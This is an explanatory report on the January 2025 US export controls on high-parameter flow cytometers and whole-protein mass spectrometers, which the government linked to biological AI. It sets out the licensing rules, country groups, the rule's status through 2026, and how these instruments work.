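# The January 2025 US export controls on laboratory instruments that produce data for biological AI

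## Background: export licenses, biological AI and the data between them

In January 2025 the United States placed new export controls on two kinds of laboratory instrument, in part because the data they produce could help train artificial intelligence (AI) for military purposes. The instruments are high-parameter flow cytometers, which pass cells one at a time through lasers and measure the light each cell scatters and emits, and certain mass spectrometers designed to analyze whole proteins. Both have many peaceful uses in medicine, food and agriculture.

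The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces controls on dual-use exports, meaning civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses, announced the controls on January 15, 2025, in *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025). The legal text, *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology To Address Dual Use Concerns About Biotechnology* (2025), was published in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and notices, and took effect on January 16, four days before Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president. In the announcement, Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of BIS, described years of work across several agencies to decide which critical technologies needed further controls.

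BIS issued the controls as an interim final rule. The US health department's *Glossary of Rulemaking Terms* defines this as a rule that an agency adopts without prior public input, puts into effect immediately and then opens to comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, an agency usually publishes a proposal and collects comments before issuing a binding rule. To skip those steps, it generally has to find "good cause" for doing so.

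BIS cited two legal grounds for skipping notice and comment and treated each as sufficient. The first is section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute from which BIS draws its main powers. The codified text on govinfo, the government's archive of official documents, exempts export-control functions from the ordinary notice-and-comment requirements and, with narrow exceptions, from ordinary judicial review. The second is the Administrative Procedure Act's exception for military and foreign affairs functions. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States, the earlier Export Administration Act contained the same exemption as section 1762, which made licensing decisions final and unreviewable.

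Because of the exemption, BIS did not have to set out its evidence in advance or answer objections before the controls took effect, and it prepared no analysis of the cost to small businesses. The public case for the controls therefore rests largely on a few paragraphs of preamble and a two-page announcement. BIS did invite comments, due by March 17, 2025.

### How the US control list works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. They center on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). *Part 738* of the EAR explains how to read these codes. The rule created 3A069 for the instruments. The 3 stands for the category "Electronics", the A stands for equipment, and 069 falls in the range 000 to 099, which BIS uses for entries it controls for national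 security reasons. A companion entry, 3E069, covers technology for developing or producing the same instruments. The E stands for technology.

The controlled instruments, including flow cytometers, are listed under electronics because BIS moved them from 3A999, an older electronics entry that groups mass spectrometers and other analytical instruments with items such as pulse amplifiers and flash x-ray machines. Entries numbered 990 to 999 carry lesser controls, chiefly for anti-terrorism or regional stability, and 3A999 required licenses for only a few countries. The move to a new entry added a new reason for control and extended the license requirement to many more countries. Goods that match no entry usually fall into a residual class called EAR99, and many of them need no license for most buyers.

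To find out whether a shipment needs a license, an exporter looks up the entry's reasons for control in the Commerce Country Chart, which has a row for each country and columns for each reason. An X where the row and column meet means the exporter needs a license. BIS gives the example of a $10,000 item bound for Chad under an invented entry, 2A000. Items under that entry are subject to two columns, one for national security and one for anti-terrorism. Chad has an X only in the national security column, so the exporter needs a license unless a license exception applies.

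A license exception allows an exporter to ship a controlled item without an individual license if set conditions are met. The invented entry offers two. One covers shipments worth up to $5,000, which rules it out here. The other, GBS, allows shipments to a broad set of countries called Country Group B if national security is the only reason for the license requirement, as *Part 740* of the EAR provides. BIS ends the example there, but Chad belongs to Country Group B, so the exporter could ship without an application provided that none of the general restrictions on exceptions applied. Entry 3A069 lists the same two columns of the chart, and exporters can use GBS to ship items it covers to many destinations.

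Country groups do much of the remaining work. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* sorts the world roughly by how far the United States trusts each government with sensitive goods:

| Group | Members |
| --- | --- |
| A | Partners in international control regimes. A:1 consists of the participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement to coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, except Malta, Russia and Ukraine |
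| B | Most countries of the world; eligible for certain license exceptions |
| D | Countries of concern, with a column for each concern: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missiles (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5) |
| E | Countries that the United States lists as supporters of terrorism or places under a unilateral embargo |

The groups overlap. Afghanistan, for instance, is in both B and D. A country's groups affect which exceptions an exporter may use and how strictly BIS reviews an application. An entry can also tie a license requirement directly to a group, without using the chart, as 3A069 does for D:5, which includes China.

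An exporter who relies on an exception certifies that the shipment meets its terms, without BIS having to approve the sale first. BIS can still suspend or revoke any exception without notice under *Part 740*, and it can order the return of goods already on their way. Some exceptions also bind the buyer. Under TSR, the exception for technology, the importer must first promise in writing not to pass the technology on to certain countries or their nationals. The January 2025 rule extended that promise for 3E069 technology to cover arms-embargoed countries and Macau as well.

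US jurisdiction over an exported instrument continues after it leaves the country. If a manufacturer in Boston sells a controlled cytometer to a dealer in Munich, the sale is an export. If the dealer then ships the cytometer to a laboratory in Shanghai, that shipment from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and it may need its own authorization from BIS. If the Boston firm knew from the start that the cytometer would only pass through Munich on its way to Shanghai, the original sale was already an export to China, because *§ 734.13 Export* treats an item as exported to its destination, not to the countries it passes through. If the Shanghai laboratory later gives the cytometer to a neighboring institute, that is a transfer (in-country), which *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The definition also covers a laboratory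 that keeps the cytometer but changes its end use.

In its *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*, BIS says that an American item stays under the EAR however many times it changes hands. The EAR also cover some foreign-made goods, either because they contain more than a set share of controlled US content or because they are the product of certain US technology. They generally do not cover a foreign instrument that meets neither condition.

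Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export. BIS treats such a release, usually called a deemed export, as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under *part 734* of the EAR, a release can happen through a conversation, or by letting a visitor inspect equipment if the inspection reveals the technology. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or people with protected status, such as refugees. It also excludes fundamental research, which BIS's *Deemed Exports* describes as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely.

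Under the new controls, deemed exports matter more to manufacturers than to the laboratories that use the machines, because 3E069 covers only technology for developing or producing them. A company may need a license under that entry to show a foreign engineer how to build a controlled cytometer, but a university does not need one to teach a foreign student to run it.

### Biological AI models

In the rule, BIS refers to "AI and biological design tools" without defining either term or naming any system. Here, the broader term "biological AI model" means a model trained mainly on biological data, such as sequences, structures or cell measurements, to predict or design biological molecules or behavior. General chatbots, by contrast, learn mostly from text. Biological AI models fall into three main kinds, based on the data they work on.

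Sequence models treat DNA, RNA or protein as a string of letters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts a hidden or following letter and is adjusted to reduce its errors, so it learns patterns that evolution has left in the sequences. It can then estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, or generate new sequences that resemble natural ones. In February 2025, the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, and its partners released Evo 2, which does both for DNA.

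Structure models predict the three-dimensional shape into which a protein chain folds. That shape largely determines what the protein can do and what will bind to it. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced in May 2024, takes the sequence of a protein along with any DNA, RNA or small molecules around it and predicts where all their atoms will sit. Designers also use structure models in reverse, to look for a sequence that would fold into a shape they want.

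Cell models are newer and attempt a harder prediction. They start from measurements of individual cells, such as how active each gene is, and try to predict how a cell will change when someone adds a drug or switches off a gene. The Arc Institute's State, released in June 2025, is one example. Flow cytometers also measure cells one by one, which makes cell models seem the kind most closely tied to the new controls. This similarity does not establish whether such a model needs cytometry data, because two instruments can record quite different things about the same cell.

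### From instrument to capability

The case for the rule depends on a chain that links instrument, sample, measurement, dataset, trained model and practical capability. A study of how drugs act on immune cells illustrates each step. The instrument, a flow cytometer, needs a sample, in this case blood cells that researchers have treated with a drug and tagged with fluorescent dyes. The measurements are the light readings from each cell as it crosses the lasers. Readings from many such samples, together with a record of who gave the blood and which drug the cells received, make a dataset. A developer uses the dataset, probably alongside others, to train a model that predicts the effect of drugs nobody has yet tried on those cells. There is a practical capability only once someone makes one of those drugs and shows that it works in a living body.

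BIS covers most of this chain in two sentences of the preamble. It says that the instruments can generate large amounts of high-quality data, and that countries of concern could misuse the data, for example by training AI systems for military applications such as human performance enhancement. In its announcement a day earlier, BIS was less specific about how the data could be used, and described analyzing the datasets to find patterns in how molecules, cells and organisms function. Neither document covers the supply of samples or the laboratory work needed to turn a prediction into a working product.

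The controls act on the first link, with new entries that cover the instruments and the technology for developing or producing them. They do not cover blood samples, light readings, datasets or trained models. A Chinese laboratory that already owned an American cytometer in January 2025 can therefore keep using it to fill its databases, so long as neither the user nor the end use changes. The rule can, however, make it harder to get another instrument. How much that slows a military program depends on how much the later links require data from that particular instrument.

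Controls on computer chips apply much later in the process, to the computing that developers use to turn a dataset into a trained model. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on January 15, revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights (the numbers that training produces) of certain advanced AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that framework. On January 16, the day of the instrument rule, BIS also published a rule on the checks that companies must carry out when they sell advanced chips.

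The chip controls and the instrument controls also use different measures. An exporter sending certain advanced chips to an arms-embargoed country under License Exception NAC must notify BIS at least 25 days ahead and report the chips' processing performance and memory bandwidth. If the chips will go into a computing cluster, the notice must also give the finished cluster's total computing power. These figures directly affect how large a model the buyer could train. For flow cytometers, except those specially designed for spectral analysis, the rule uses a threshold of 26 detectors or channels. That number roughly indicates how much an instrument can record about a single cell, but not how many cells the buyer will measure or whether anyone will train a model on the results.

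## What the rule controls and where a license is needed

Entry 3A069 covers the instruments, and entry 3E069 covers the related technology. Both have the same reasons for control and the same licensing policy. Most of the rule's complexity is in how it treats different destinations.

### The two new entries

Entry 3A069 has two paragraphs. Paragraph .a covers flow cytometers and cell sorters (machines that also separate the cells they measure) if they are specially designed for spectral analysis or have 26 or more detectors or channels. It therefore covers a spectral cytometer with only 20 detectors, as well as a conventional one with 30.

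Paragraph .b covers liquid chromatography mass spectrometers, which separate the molecules in a liquid sample and then measure their masses. It applies only to instruments specially designed for top-down proteomics, the analysis of whole proteins without first cutting them into fragments. BIS's announcement described them more broadly as specially designed for "proteomics", which would also include instruments built to analyze fragments. Exporters have to apply the narrower wording in the regulation.

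The instruments were previously listed under 3A999, which required a license only for exports to Iraq and Pakistan, for regional stability reasons, and to North Korea, for anti-terrorism reasons. The law firm WilmerHale called items in that entry "relatively lightly controlled" in *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025). The entry itself did not require a license for a sale to an ordinary civilian laboratory in China. Mass spectrometers that fall outside paragraph .b and have no other entry remain in 3A999, under the same license requirements.

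The scope of 3E069 depends on how the EAR define "development" and "production." "Development" means the stages before serial production, such as design and prototyping, and "production" means the stages of manufacture, including assembly and testing. 3E069 would likely cover the engineering drawings that a factory needs to build a controlled cytometer.

BIS left "use", the EAR's term for operating, installing, maintaining and repairing an item, out of 3E069. The omission looks deliberate, because BIS controls use technology elsewhere. For example, entry 2E101 in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's continuously updated online text of the list, covers technology for using certain industrial equipment.

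### Three reasons for control

The national security control covers the most destinations. Both entries fall under the second national security column of the Commerce Country Chart, so an exporter needs a license for every destination outside Country Group A:1.

The regional stability control requires a license for Macau and for the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5. The national security control already covers all of these destinations because none is in Group A:1. The regional stability control still has an effect because it adds a second reason for requiring the license, and some license exceptions apply only where national security is the sole reason.

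The anti-terrorism control applies through the first anti-terrorism column of the chart. It adds little here because it requires a license for few destinations. In August 2026, for example, BIS left some civilian drones under that column only, and exporters can now send them to most destinations without a license, as Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* explains.

The license requirement in the January 2025 rule covers every country outside Country Group A:1, whether or not BIS has a particular concern about it. That is much broader than BIS described in the preamble, where it wrote that the controls would apply only to destinations that present a concern of misuse or diversion. Exceptions bring the rule closer to that description by allowing many of those sales without an application.

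### How BIS reviews applications

BIS reviews a license application under a presumption of denial if the destination is Macau, is in Group E, or is in both D:1 and D:5, as China is. This means BIS refuses the license unless the applicant shows why it should grant it.

BIS reviews all other applications case by case. For national security purposes, it asks whether the item would make a significant contribution to any country's military potential in a way that would harm US security. BIS does not define a "significant contribution" for a cytometer, or say how many instruments a laboratory can have before it becomes a concern.

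Because the rule requires a country to be in both D:1 and D:5, a country in D:1 for national security reasons but not under a US arms embargo gets case-by-case review. So does an arms-embargoed country outside D:1, unless it is also in Group E.

A country's treatment can therefore change without any amendment to the instrument rule. Cambodia was in both D:1 and D:5 when the rule took effect. BIS removed it from D:5 in February 2026 but left it in D:1, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). As a result, an application to send a controlled cytometer to Cambodia now gets case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, and the regional stability requirement no longer applies.

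### License exceptions and their limits

Entry 3A069 further limits License Exception GBS by excluding destinations "subject to the RS control in 3A999", where RS stands for regional stability. The entry does not name these countries, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) identifies them as Iraq and Pakistan.

GBS should be unavailable for Afghanistan because the regional stability control also requires a license there. An exporter who read only the GBS line in 3A069 might miss this, because the line does not mention D:5 countries, some of which, including Afghanistan, are also in Group B. BIS also made the exception for low-value shipments unavailable for 3A069, so an exporter cannot avoid an application by keeping a shipment's value low.

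The corresponding exception for technology in 3E069 is TSR. BIS made it unavailable for Macau, Iraq, Pakistan and all D:5 countries, and the importer's written promise covers the same places. For example, a Brazilian company that receives production drawings under TSR must promise not to send them to Pakistan or release them to a Pakistani national. The restriction on releasing them to nationals could affect whom the company assigns to the work, even if the drawings never leave Brazil.

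### One cytometer, six destinations

Suppose a US manufacturer sells the same 30-detector research cytometer to six civilian laboratories, none subject to a separate restriction. The results below use the country groups that applied when the rule took effect.

| Destination | Relevant grouping | License requirement | License exception GBS | Review of an application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
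| Germany | A:1 | None | Not needed | None |
| Brazil | B; outside A:1 and D | National security | Available | None if the exporter uses GBS |
| Vietnam | D:1; outside B and D:5 | National security | Unavailable | Case by case |
| Pakistan | D; outside D:1 and D:5 | National security | Closed by 3A069 | Case by case |
| Macau | Outside D:5, but named in the rule | National security and regional stability | Unavailable | Presumption of denial |
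| China | D:1 and D:5 | National security and regional stability | Unavailable | Presumption of denial |

For Brazil, the manufacturer must make sure that the sale meets the terms of GBS, but it does not have to wait for BIS. The rules for advanced chips are now stricter. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for chips bound for Brazil and four other countries where BIS saw a higher risk of diversion. It waives the requirement for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. The rule added these countries to a requirement that already covered D:1, D:4 and D:5, so Brazil was evidently still outside those groups.

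The manufacturer cannot use GBS for either Vietnam or Pakistan. Vietnam is outside Group B, and 3A069 rules out the exception for Pakistan by reference to 3A999. This would change for Vietnam if BIS moved the country from D:1 to Group B. Miller Chevalier's review, which runs to mid-2026 but covers only selected changes, mentions no new grouping for any of the six destinations.

The rule names Macau because it is outside D:5. Otherwise, exports to Macau would have received case-by-case review, and a buyer in mainland China might have routed a purchase through it. Hong Kong needs no separate mention because US export controls treat it as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC*, 2026).

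Now suppose the Chinese laboratory orders a different 30-detector model, one that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator, has cleared for clinical use. BIS excludes such a machine from 3A069 if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a medical device that the FDA has authorized or that is exempt from the usual premarket notification. Qualifying authorizations range from clearance, where the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, to full premarket approval. Second, the device must appear in the product listings that manufacturers file with the FDA.

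If the cleared cytometer meets both conditions, it most likely falls back into 3A999, and the exporter needs no license for China under that entry. The exclusion depends entirely on the machine's regulatory status. BIS does not require the buyer to be a hospital or to use the cytometer for diagnosis, so a research institute could in principle buy one and use it to build a dataset. Whether that is a serious gap depends on how many high-parameter instruments have FDA authorization and how closely they match the research models.

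Either cytometer may still need a license, depending on who the buyer is. The EAR impose extra requirements on sales to companies and institutions on the Entity List, which names parties that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. BIS added 11 Chinese entities to that list on the day of the instrument rule, including companies of the AI developer Zhipu. An exporter selling to a listed buyer would have to check the terms of the listing, even if 3A069 did not cover the machine.

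### Export filings and shipments already under way

To improve tracking, BIS also required exporters to file Electronic Export Information, a record of the goods, their value and the parties to the sale, for every 3A069 instrument sent to a Group D country. Exporters generally already had to file for shipments worth more than $2,500 or sent under a license, so the requirement probably changes little for an expensive new cytometer. It does make clear that exporters must file for cheaper used machines sent to a Group D country under an exception. The requirement covers only exports from the United States, so BIS gets no equivalent record when a dealer in Munich ships an American cytometer to Egypt.

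The rule took effect on the day of publication, with a narrow savings clause for shipments already on their way. If a carrier was taking an instrument to its port of export on January 16, 2025, under an actual order, the exporter had until February 18 to complete the shipment under the old terms. A cytometer still in the manufacturer's warehouse on January 16 needed a license if its destination required one, even if the buyer had signed a contract and paid months earlier.

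### What the rule leaves outside

The two entries do not cover data, trained models, or the operation of an instrument. A laboratory in Germany therefore needs no license under them to run samples for a Chinese client and send back the results, although other laws may restrict this. 3A069 also does not cover DNA sequencers, even though they produce the sequences that many biological AI models learn from.

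BIS removed the separate control on AI model weights, entry 4E091, when it formally rescinded the AI diffusion framework in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. BIS said that it had never enforced the framework.

Entry 3A069 covers only complete instruments. Unlike some other entries, such as the one for firearms, it does not list parts and accessories, and BIS created no matching entry for software. A laboratory in Shanghai therefore does not need a license under 3A069 or 3E069 to replace a failed detector or update its analysis program, though another entry might apply to a particular part. This may let laboratories that already own the instruments keep them running longer than they had planned.

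### BIS's estimate of the paperwork

BIS expected the rule to add about 1,170 licenses and 580 hours of paperwork a year, allowing 29.7 minutes for each application. The added time is a little over 14 working weeks for one person. It increases the 38,826 hours that BIS already counted for the same set of forms by about 1.5 percent.

The estimate covers the time needed to fill in and submit an application, which is probably one of the smaller burdens. Before applying, an exporter has to decide whether its instrument is specially designed for one of the listed purposes, check the buyer and find out how the buyer intends to use the machine. A sale under GBS requires much of the same work, but the estimate leaves it out because it needs no application. The estimate also excludes the wait for a decision, sales lost when BIS refuses a license or a customer turns to another supplier, and research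 that laboratories have to delay or abandon after a refusal.

BIS also did not explain how it arrived at its estimate of 1,170 license applications. It gave no breakdown by country, by type of instrument, or between instruments and technology, and it did not forecast how many applications it would refuse. The estimate cannot be used to measure lost trade with China. Some of the applications would concern countries such as Vietnam, where approval is possible, and many exporters may never apply for a Chinese customer because they expect a refusal.

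### Status in December 2026

The rule appears to remain in force in its interim form. BIS prepared a final version that went through White House review, but it does not appear to have been published.

BIS designated the interim rule a significant regulatory action, a category reviewed by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office (OMB). That office received a final rule on September 23, 2025, according to *BIS Sends Lab Equipment Final Rule to OMB* (2025), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal security rules. The office approved the rule on December 11, according to the same blog's *OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025). The blogger expected it to appear in the Federal Register the following week.

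Approval allows an agency to publish a rule but does not change the regulations. On August 12, 2026, eight months after the approval, eCFR still showed 3A069 with its January 2025 wording, including a drafting error. The entry cites § 742.6(a)(12) for the regional stability requirement, which BIS had placed in (a)(13). A final rule would have been the obvious time to correct the reference. Miller Chevalier likewise lists the original rule among the events of 2025 and mentions no later change to it. It also describes a general slowdown at BIS, with high staff turnover and a long government shutdown, which may partly explain why the entry had not changed.

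No amendment or withdrawal was evident by December 2026. But the August text is the latest firm evidence, so an exporter would need to check the current regulations before a sale.

Two details hint that BIS meant to do more than confirm the interim text. BIS said in the government's Spring 2025 regulatory agenda that it was "finalizing revisions" to the rule. The title of the final version also refers to laboratory equipment and related "Technology and Software", while the interim title mentions technology but not software. BIS may have planned to add a software entry, but a title is weak evidence of a rule's contents.

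BIS can also undo most of an interim rule after public comment, as it did with a rule on civilian firearms. It issued that rule in April 2024, received nearly 13,000 comments, most of them duplicates, and rescinded nearly all of it in *Revision of Firearms License Requirements*, published on September 30, 2025. BIS concluded that the burden on exporters was too great for the security benefit. Manufacturers had estimated that the restrictions would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year in lost sales. The paperwork estimate for laboratory instruments does not include lost sales.

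BIS nevertheless kept the four new control-list entries from the firearms rule, saying that they helped it track exports and direct enforcement, and that exporters had already borne the cost of adjusting to them. It could do the same with the instruments, keeping 3A069 to track sales while relaxing the license requirement. In the January 2025 preamble, BIS named greater transparency in trade flows as one benefit of that rule's new entries. But the firearms decision also reflected the Trump administration's wish to reduce burdens on gun owners and the firearms industry, so it is weak evidence of how the same administration would treat instruments that BIS controls because of their possible military use by countries such as China.

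## The instruments and where the rule draws the line

BIS describes the controlled instruments in two short paragraphs of 3A069 and wrote "N/A" on the entry's line for definitions. Exporters therefore have to decide for themselves, based on how the instruments work, what counts as a detector or a channel, what makes a cytometer spectral, and when a mass spectrometer is "specially designed" for whole proteins.

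### How a flow cytometer works

A flow cytometer measures chosen molecules on or inside individual cells. Suppose an immunologist wants to count the helper T cells in a blood sample. These cells carry a protein called CD4 on their surface, so she adds antibodies, which are proteins that attach tightly to one particular target, in this case CD4. The supplier has attached a fluorescent dye to each antibody, so cells with more CD4 pick up more dye. She can add antibodies against other proteins to the same tube, using a different dye for each protein.

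The cytometer draws the sample into a narrow stream so the cells pass the lasers in single file. Light scattered forward roughly indicates a cell's size, and light scattered to the side indicates how complex its interior is. The lasers also make the dyes glow. Optics send different wavelengths of this glow to different detectors. Each detector converts the flash into an electrical pulse, which the electronics turn into a number.

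The result is a table with one row for each cell and one column for each measurement. A helper T cell has a high number in the CD4 column and low numbers in the columns for proteins typical of other cells. The table covers only the molecules that the immunologist labeled with antibodies, even if the cells contain large amounts of others.

A cell sorter separates the cells while they are still moving. In a common design, the stream breaks into droplets, the machine gives an electric charge to each droplet that holds a wanted cell, and charged plates pull those droplets into a separate tube. Cytek Biosciences, a California manufacturer, says in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) that its sorter can run the same 50-marker tests as its analyzers. The cells come out alive, so researchers can then sequence their RNA or study their proteins. A sorter therefore also contributes to datasets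 that other instruments produce.

### Detectors, channels, colors and parameters

BIS set its threshold at 26 "detectors or channels". Laboratories and manufacturers also count colors and parameters, and the four counts for a single machine can differ widely.

| Term | What it usually counts |
| --- | --- |
| Detector | Light sensors in the instrument |
| Channel | Separate streams of readings, often one for each detector |
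| Color | Different dyes in the sample |
| Parameter | All the quantities that the instrument records for a cell, including scattered light |

One of Cytek's simplest machines, the Muse Micro, measures five parameters, but only three are fluorescence channels, so it can detect at most three colors. The other two are forward and side scatter.

In a conventional cytometer, each dye has its own detector. Filters let through only part of the dye's glow, ideally the part where it is brightest and other dyes are faint. *Using Spectral Flow Cytometry for CAR T-Cell Clinical Trials*, a 2024 review, explains that this design limits the number of colors because the dyes have to match the machine's filters and their brightest wavelengths must be far enough apart.

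A spectral cytometer spreads the glow across many detectors and records its whole spectrum, without assigning any detector to a particular dye. Two dyes that are brightest at nearly the same wavelength can still have spectra that differ elsewhere, and software can use the difference to tell them apart.

### Spectral unmixing

The calculation that separates the dyes is called unmixing. Let y be the list of detector readings from one cell, and a the unknown amounts of the dyes. M is a matrix, a table of numbers, that gives the reading each detector would show for one unit of each dye. Then:

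y = Ma + error

A laboratory finds M by staining control samples with one dye at a time and recording each dye's spectrum, as the review *Spectral flow cytometry for high-dimensional immune profiling* describes. In the example below, three detectors measure a cell that carries 100 units of dye A and 50 of dye B.

| Detector | Reading per unit of A | Reading per unit of B | Total reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
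| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 15 |

The software uses the two patterns and the total readings to calculate the amount of each dye. Only dye B reaches detector 3, so its amount is 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50. That much dye B adds 5 to the reading at detector 1. The other 80 comes from dye A, so its amount is 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. These amounts also match the reading at detector 2, because 0.2 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 50.

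Real readings contain noise, partly because photons arrive at random. Suppose detector 3 shows 18 instead of 15. The shortcut above would then give 60 units of dye B, which is 20 percent too high. Least squares, a standard method, uses the formula a = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀy to find the amounts that best fit all the readings. It gives 99.3 units of dye A and 52.2 of dye B, and the error is small because the method also uses the readings from the other two detectors.

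Extra detectors help much less when the dyes have similar patterns. Suppose a dye C replaces dye B and has the pattern (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), close to dye A's. A cell with 100 units of A and 50 of C gives readings of 115, 30 and 5. If detector 3 again reads 3 units too high, least squares gives 75 units of A and 78 of C. A researcher would conclude that the two amounts were about equal, although the cell carried twice as much A as C.

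Mage, Konecny and Mair (2025), in *Measurement and prediction of unmixing-dependent spreading in spectral flow cytometry panels*, studied this problem in real instruments. They took readings from cells stained with 20 dyes and unmixed them twice, first with a matrix for those 20 dyes and then with one for 51. The 51-dye matrix gave much more widely scattered results from the same raw data. In another test, with a matrix for 64 dyes, the scatter nearly reached the level of a bright CD4 signal. With 70 dyes on a 78-detector instrument, the data were "essentially unusable".

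They found the effect on every spectral instrument they tested, including machines from Sony, Cytek and BD Biosciences, where one of the researchers works. They also show how to predict it from the dyes' spectra before a lab orders any reagents. For two dyes, the inflation factor is 1/√(1 − s²), where s measures how similar the spectra are and equals 1 if the spectra have the same shape. The factor is about 1.07 for dyes A and B and 7.1 for dyes A and C.

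Conventional cytometers need a similar correction, called compensation, because some of each dye's light reaches detectors meant for other dyes. The 2025 review *Spectral Flow Cytometry* explains that the compensation matrix is square because there are as many detectors as dyes. Spectral methods can also treat the cells' natural glow as another dye. According to *Beyond the Limits*, another 2025 review, that glow can otherwise hide real signals or produce false ones.

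### How much data a cytometer produces

A cytometer that measures 40 markers on each of 10,000 cells a second would record 10,000 × 40 × 3,600 = 1.44 billion values in an hour of continuous running. These are round numbers for illustration, and real runs can be well above or below them.

Some instruments are faster. Cytek gives a maximum of 65,000 events a second for its Aurora Evo. But an event is anything that triggers a measurement, including debris and pairs of cells stuck together, which analysts usually discard. A spectral machine can also save the raw detector readings alongside the unmixed results. With 78 detectors, the machine in the example would produce about 2.8 billion raw readings an hour.

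Few laboratories could keep up this pace. At 10,000 cells a second, a tube of one million cells lasts 100 seconds and yields 40 million values. The operator or an automatic loader then has to supply the next sample, which someone must already have collected, stained and washed. For much of the day, the supply of prepared samples may limit output more than the cytometer does.

A large number of values can also contain little variety. Analyzing one donor's blood for an hour would give 36 million rows, all about the same person on the same day. A shorter run with samples from 100 donors would give fewer rows but show how people differ. In the preamble, BIS refers to "large amounts" of data but gives no figure for the number of values or the variety of samples.

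### Mass spectrometry of whole proteins

A mass spectrometer identifies molecules from their mass and electric charge. In the controlled type, a liquid first carries the sample through a column packed with material that holds some molecules back longer than others, so they emerge at different times. This step is called liquid chromatography. The instrument then charges the molecules, turning them into ions, and measures their ratio of mass to charge. Many instruments can also select an ion, break it apart and measure the pieces, which is called tandem mass spectrometry, or MS/MS. Paragraph .b covers instruments with or without this second stage if they meet the top-down condition.

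Researchers can prepare proteins for this analysis in two ways. In bottom-up proteomics, they use an enzyme to cut the proteins into short fragments called peptides. The instrument measures the peptides, and software works out which proteins they came from. In top-down proteomics, researchers skip the enzyme, and the instrument itself breaks the proteins if necessary.

The top-down method has the advantage that it can identify a proteoform, one exact molecular form of a protein. Cells often modify a protein after making it, for instance by adding phosphate groups. A protein with three sites that may each carry a phosphate has 2³ = 8 possible forms, and one with ten such sites has 1,024.

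Suppose half the copies of the three-site protein carry all three phosphates and the other half carry none. If the enzyme cuts between the sites, each site ends up on a separate peptide. The bottom-up results would show each site occupied half the time, but so would the results for a random mixture of all eight forms. A measurement of the whole protein would show two masses about 240 daltons apart (a hydrogen atom weighs about one dalton). If some copies carried a single phosphate, the mass alone would not show which site it was on, and the instrument would have to break the protein to locate the phosphate.

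Analyzing whole proteins requires a high-resolution instrument, which can separate ions with nearly the same mass-to-charge ratio. Some carbon atoms are naturally one dalton heavier than others, so each kind of molecule appears as a series of closely spaced peaks. For an ion of mass m and charge z, the peaks lie near m/z and are 1/z apart, so the resolving power needed to tell neighboring peaks apart is roughly (m/z) ÷ (1/z) = m. That is about 1,500 for a peptide of 1,500 daltons and about 30,000 for a protein of 30,000 daltons, though clear separation takes more in both cases.

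High resolution alone does not show that an instrument is meant for whole proteins, because some peptide measurements need it too. Two common modifications, acetylation and trimethylation, add masses that differ by only 0.036 daltons. To separate them by mass on the 1,500-dalton peptide, an instrument needs a resolving power of about 41,000, which is more than it needs to separate the isotope peaks of the 30,000-dalton protein.

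Top-down analysis generally identifies fewer proteins per run than bottom-up analysis, and it works best with small, abundant proteins. Copies of a large protein can pick up different numbers of charges, which divides the protein's signal among many peaks, so if the protein is scarce, its signal may be too weak to distinguish from noise. Whole proteins are also harder to separate in the column, and large ones may not break into enough fragments to show where each modification is.

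These limits fit only part of BIS's reasoning, which rests on both the quantity and quality of the data. Top-down instruments can provide unusually exact information about each protein, but a laboratory trying to measure as many proteins as possible would usually choose the bottom-up method. BIS did not explain why it left out instruments designed for that method. It described the controlled spectrometers as tools to quantify unknown biomolecular structures and characterize molecules, but many other mass spectrometers can also do this.

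### When is a mass spectrometer "specially designed"?

The hardest case under paragraph .b is a general-purpose, high-resolution mass spectrometer that laboratories use for peptides, drug residues and whole proteins. It can do top-down proteomics, but the entry covers it only if it is "specially designed" for that purpose.

BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explains that the definition of "specially designed" works differently for parts and for complete products. A part is exempt if, for instance, it is a common fastener or its maker developed it for general use with no particular product in mind. These exemptions don't cover complete instruments, so the only test for an instrument is whether its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or functions described in the entry.

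BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, an online guide for exporters, illustrates the test with a garage door opener. Another entry on the control list covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. Someone could use a garage door opener's encoded signal for this purpose, but BIS says the opener does not meet the test because its range is short and its encoding is too simple. A device with a longer range, stronger encoding and signals specific to blasting caps would meet it. BIS wants a "direct and proximate causal relationship" between the property and the controlled function.

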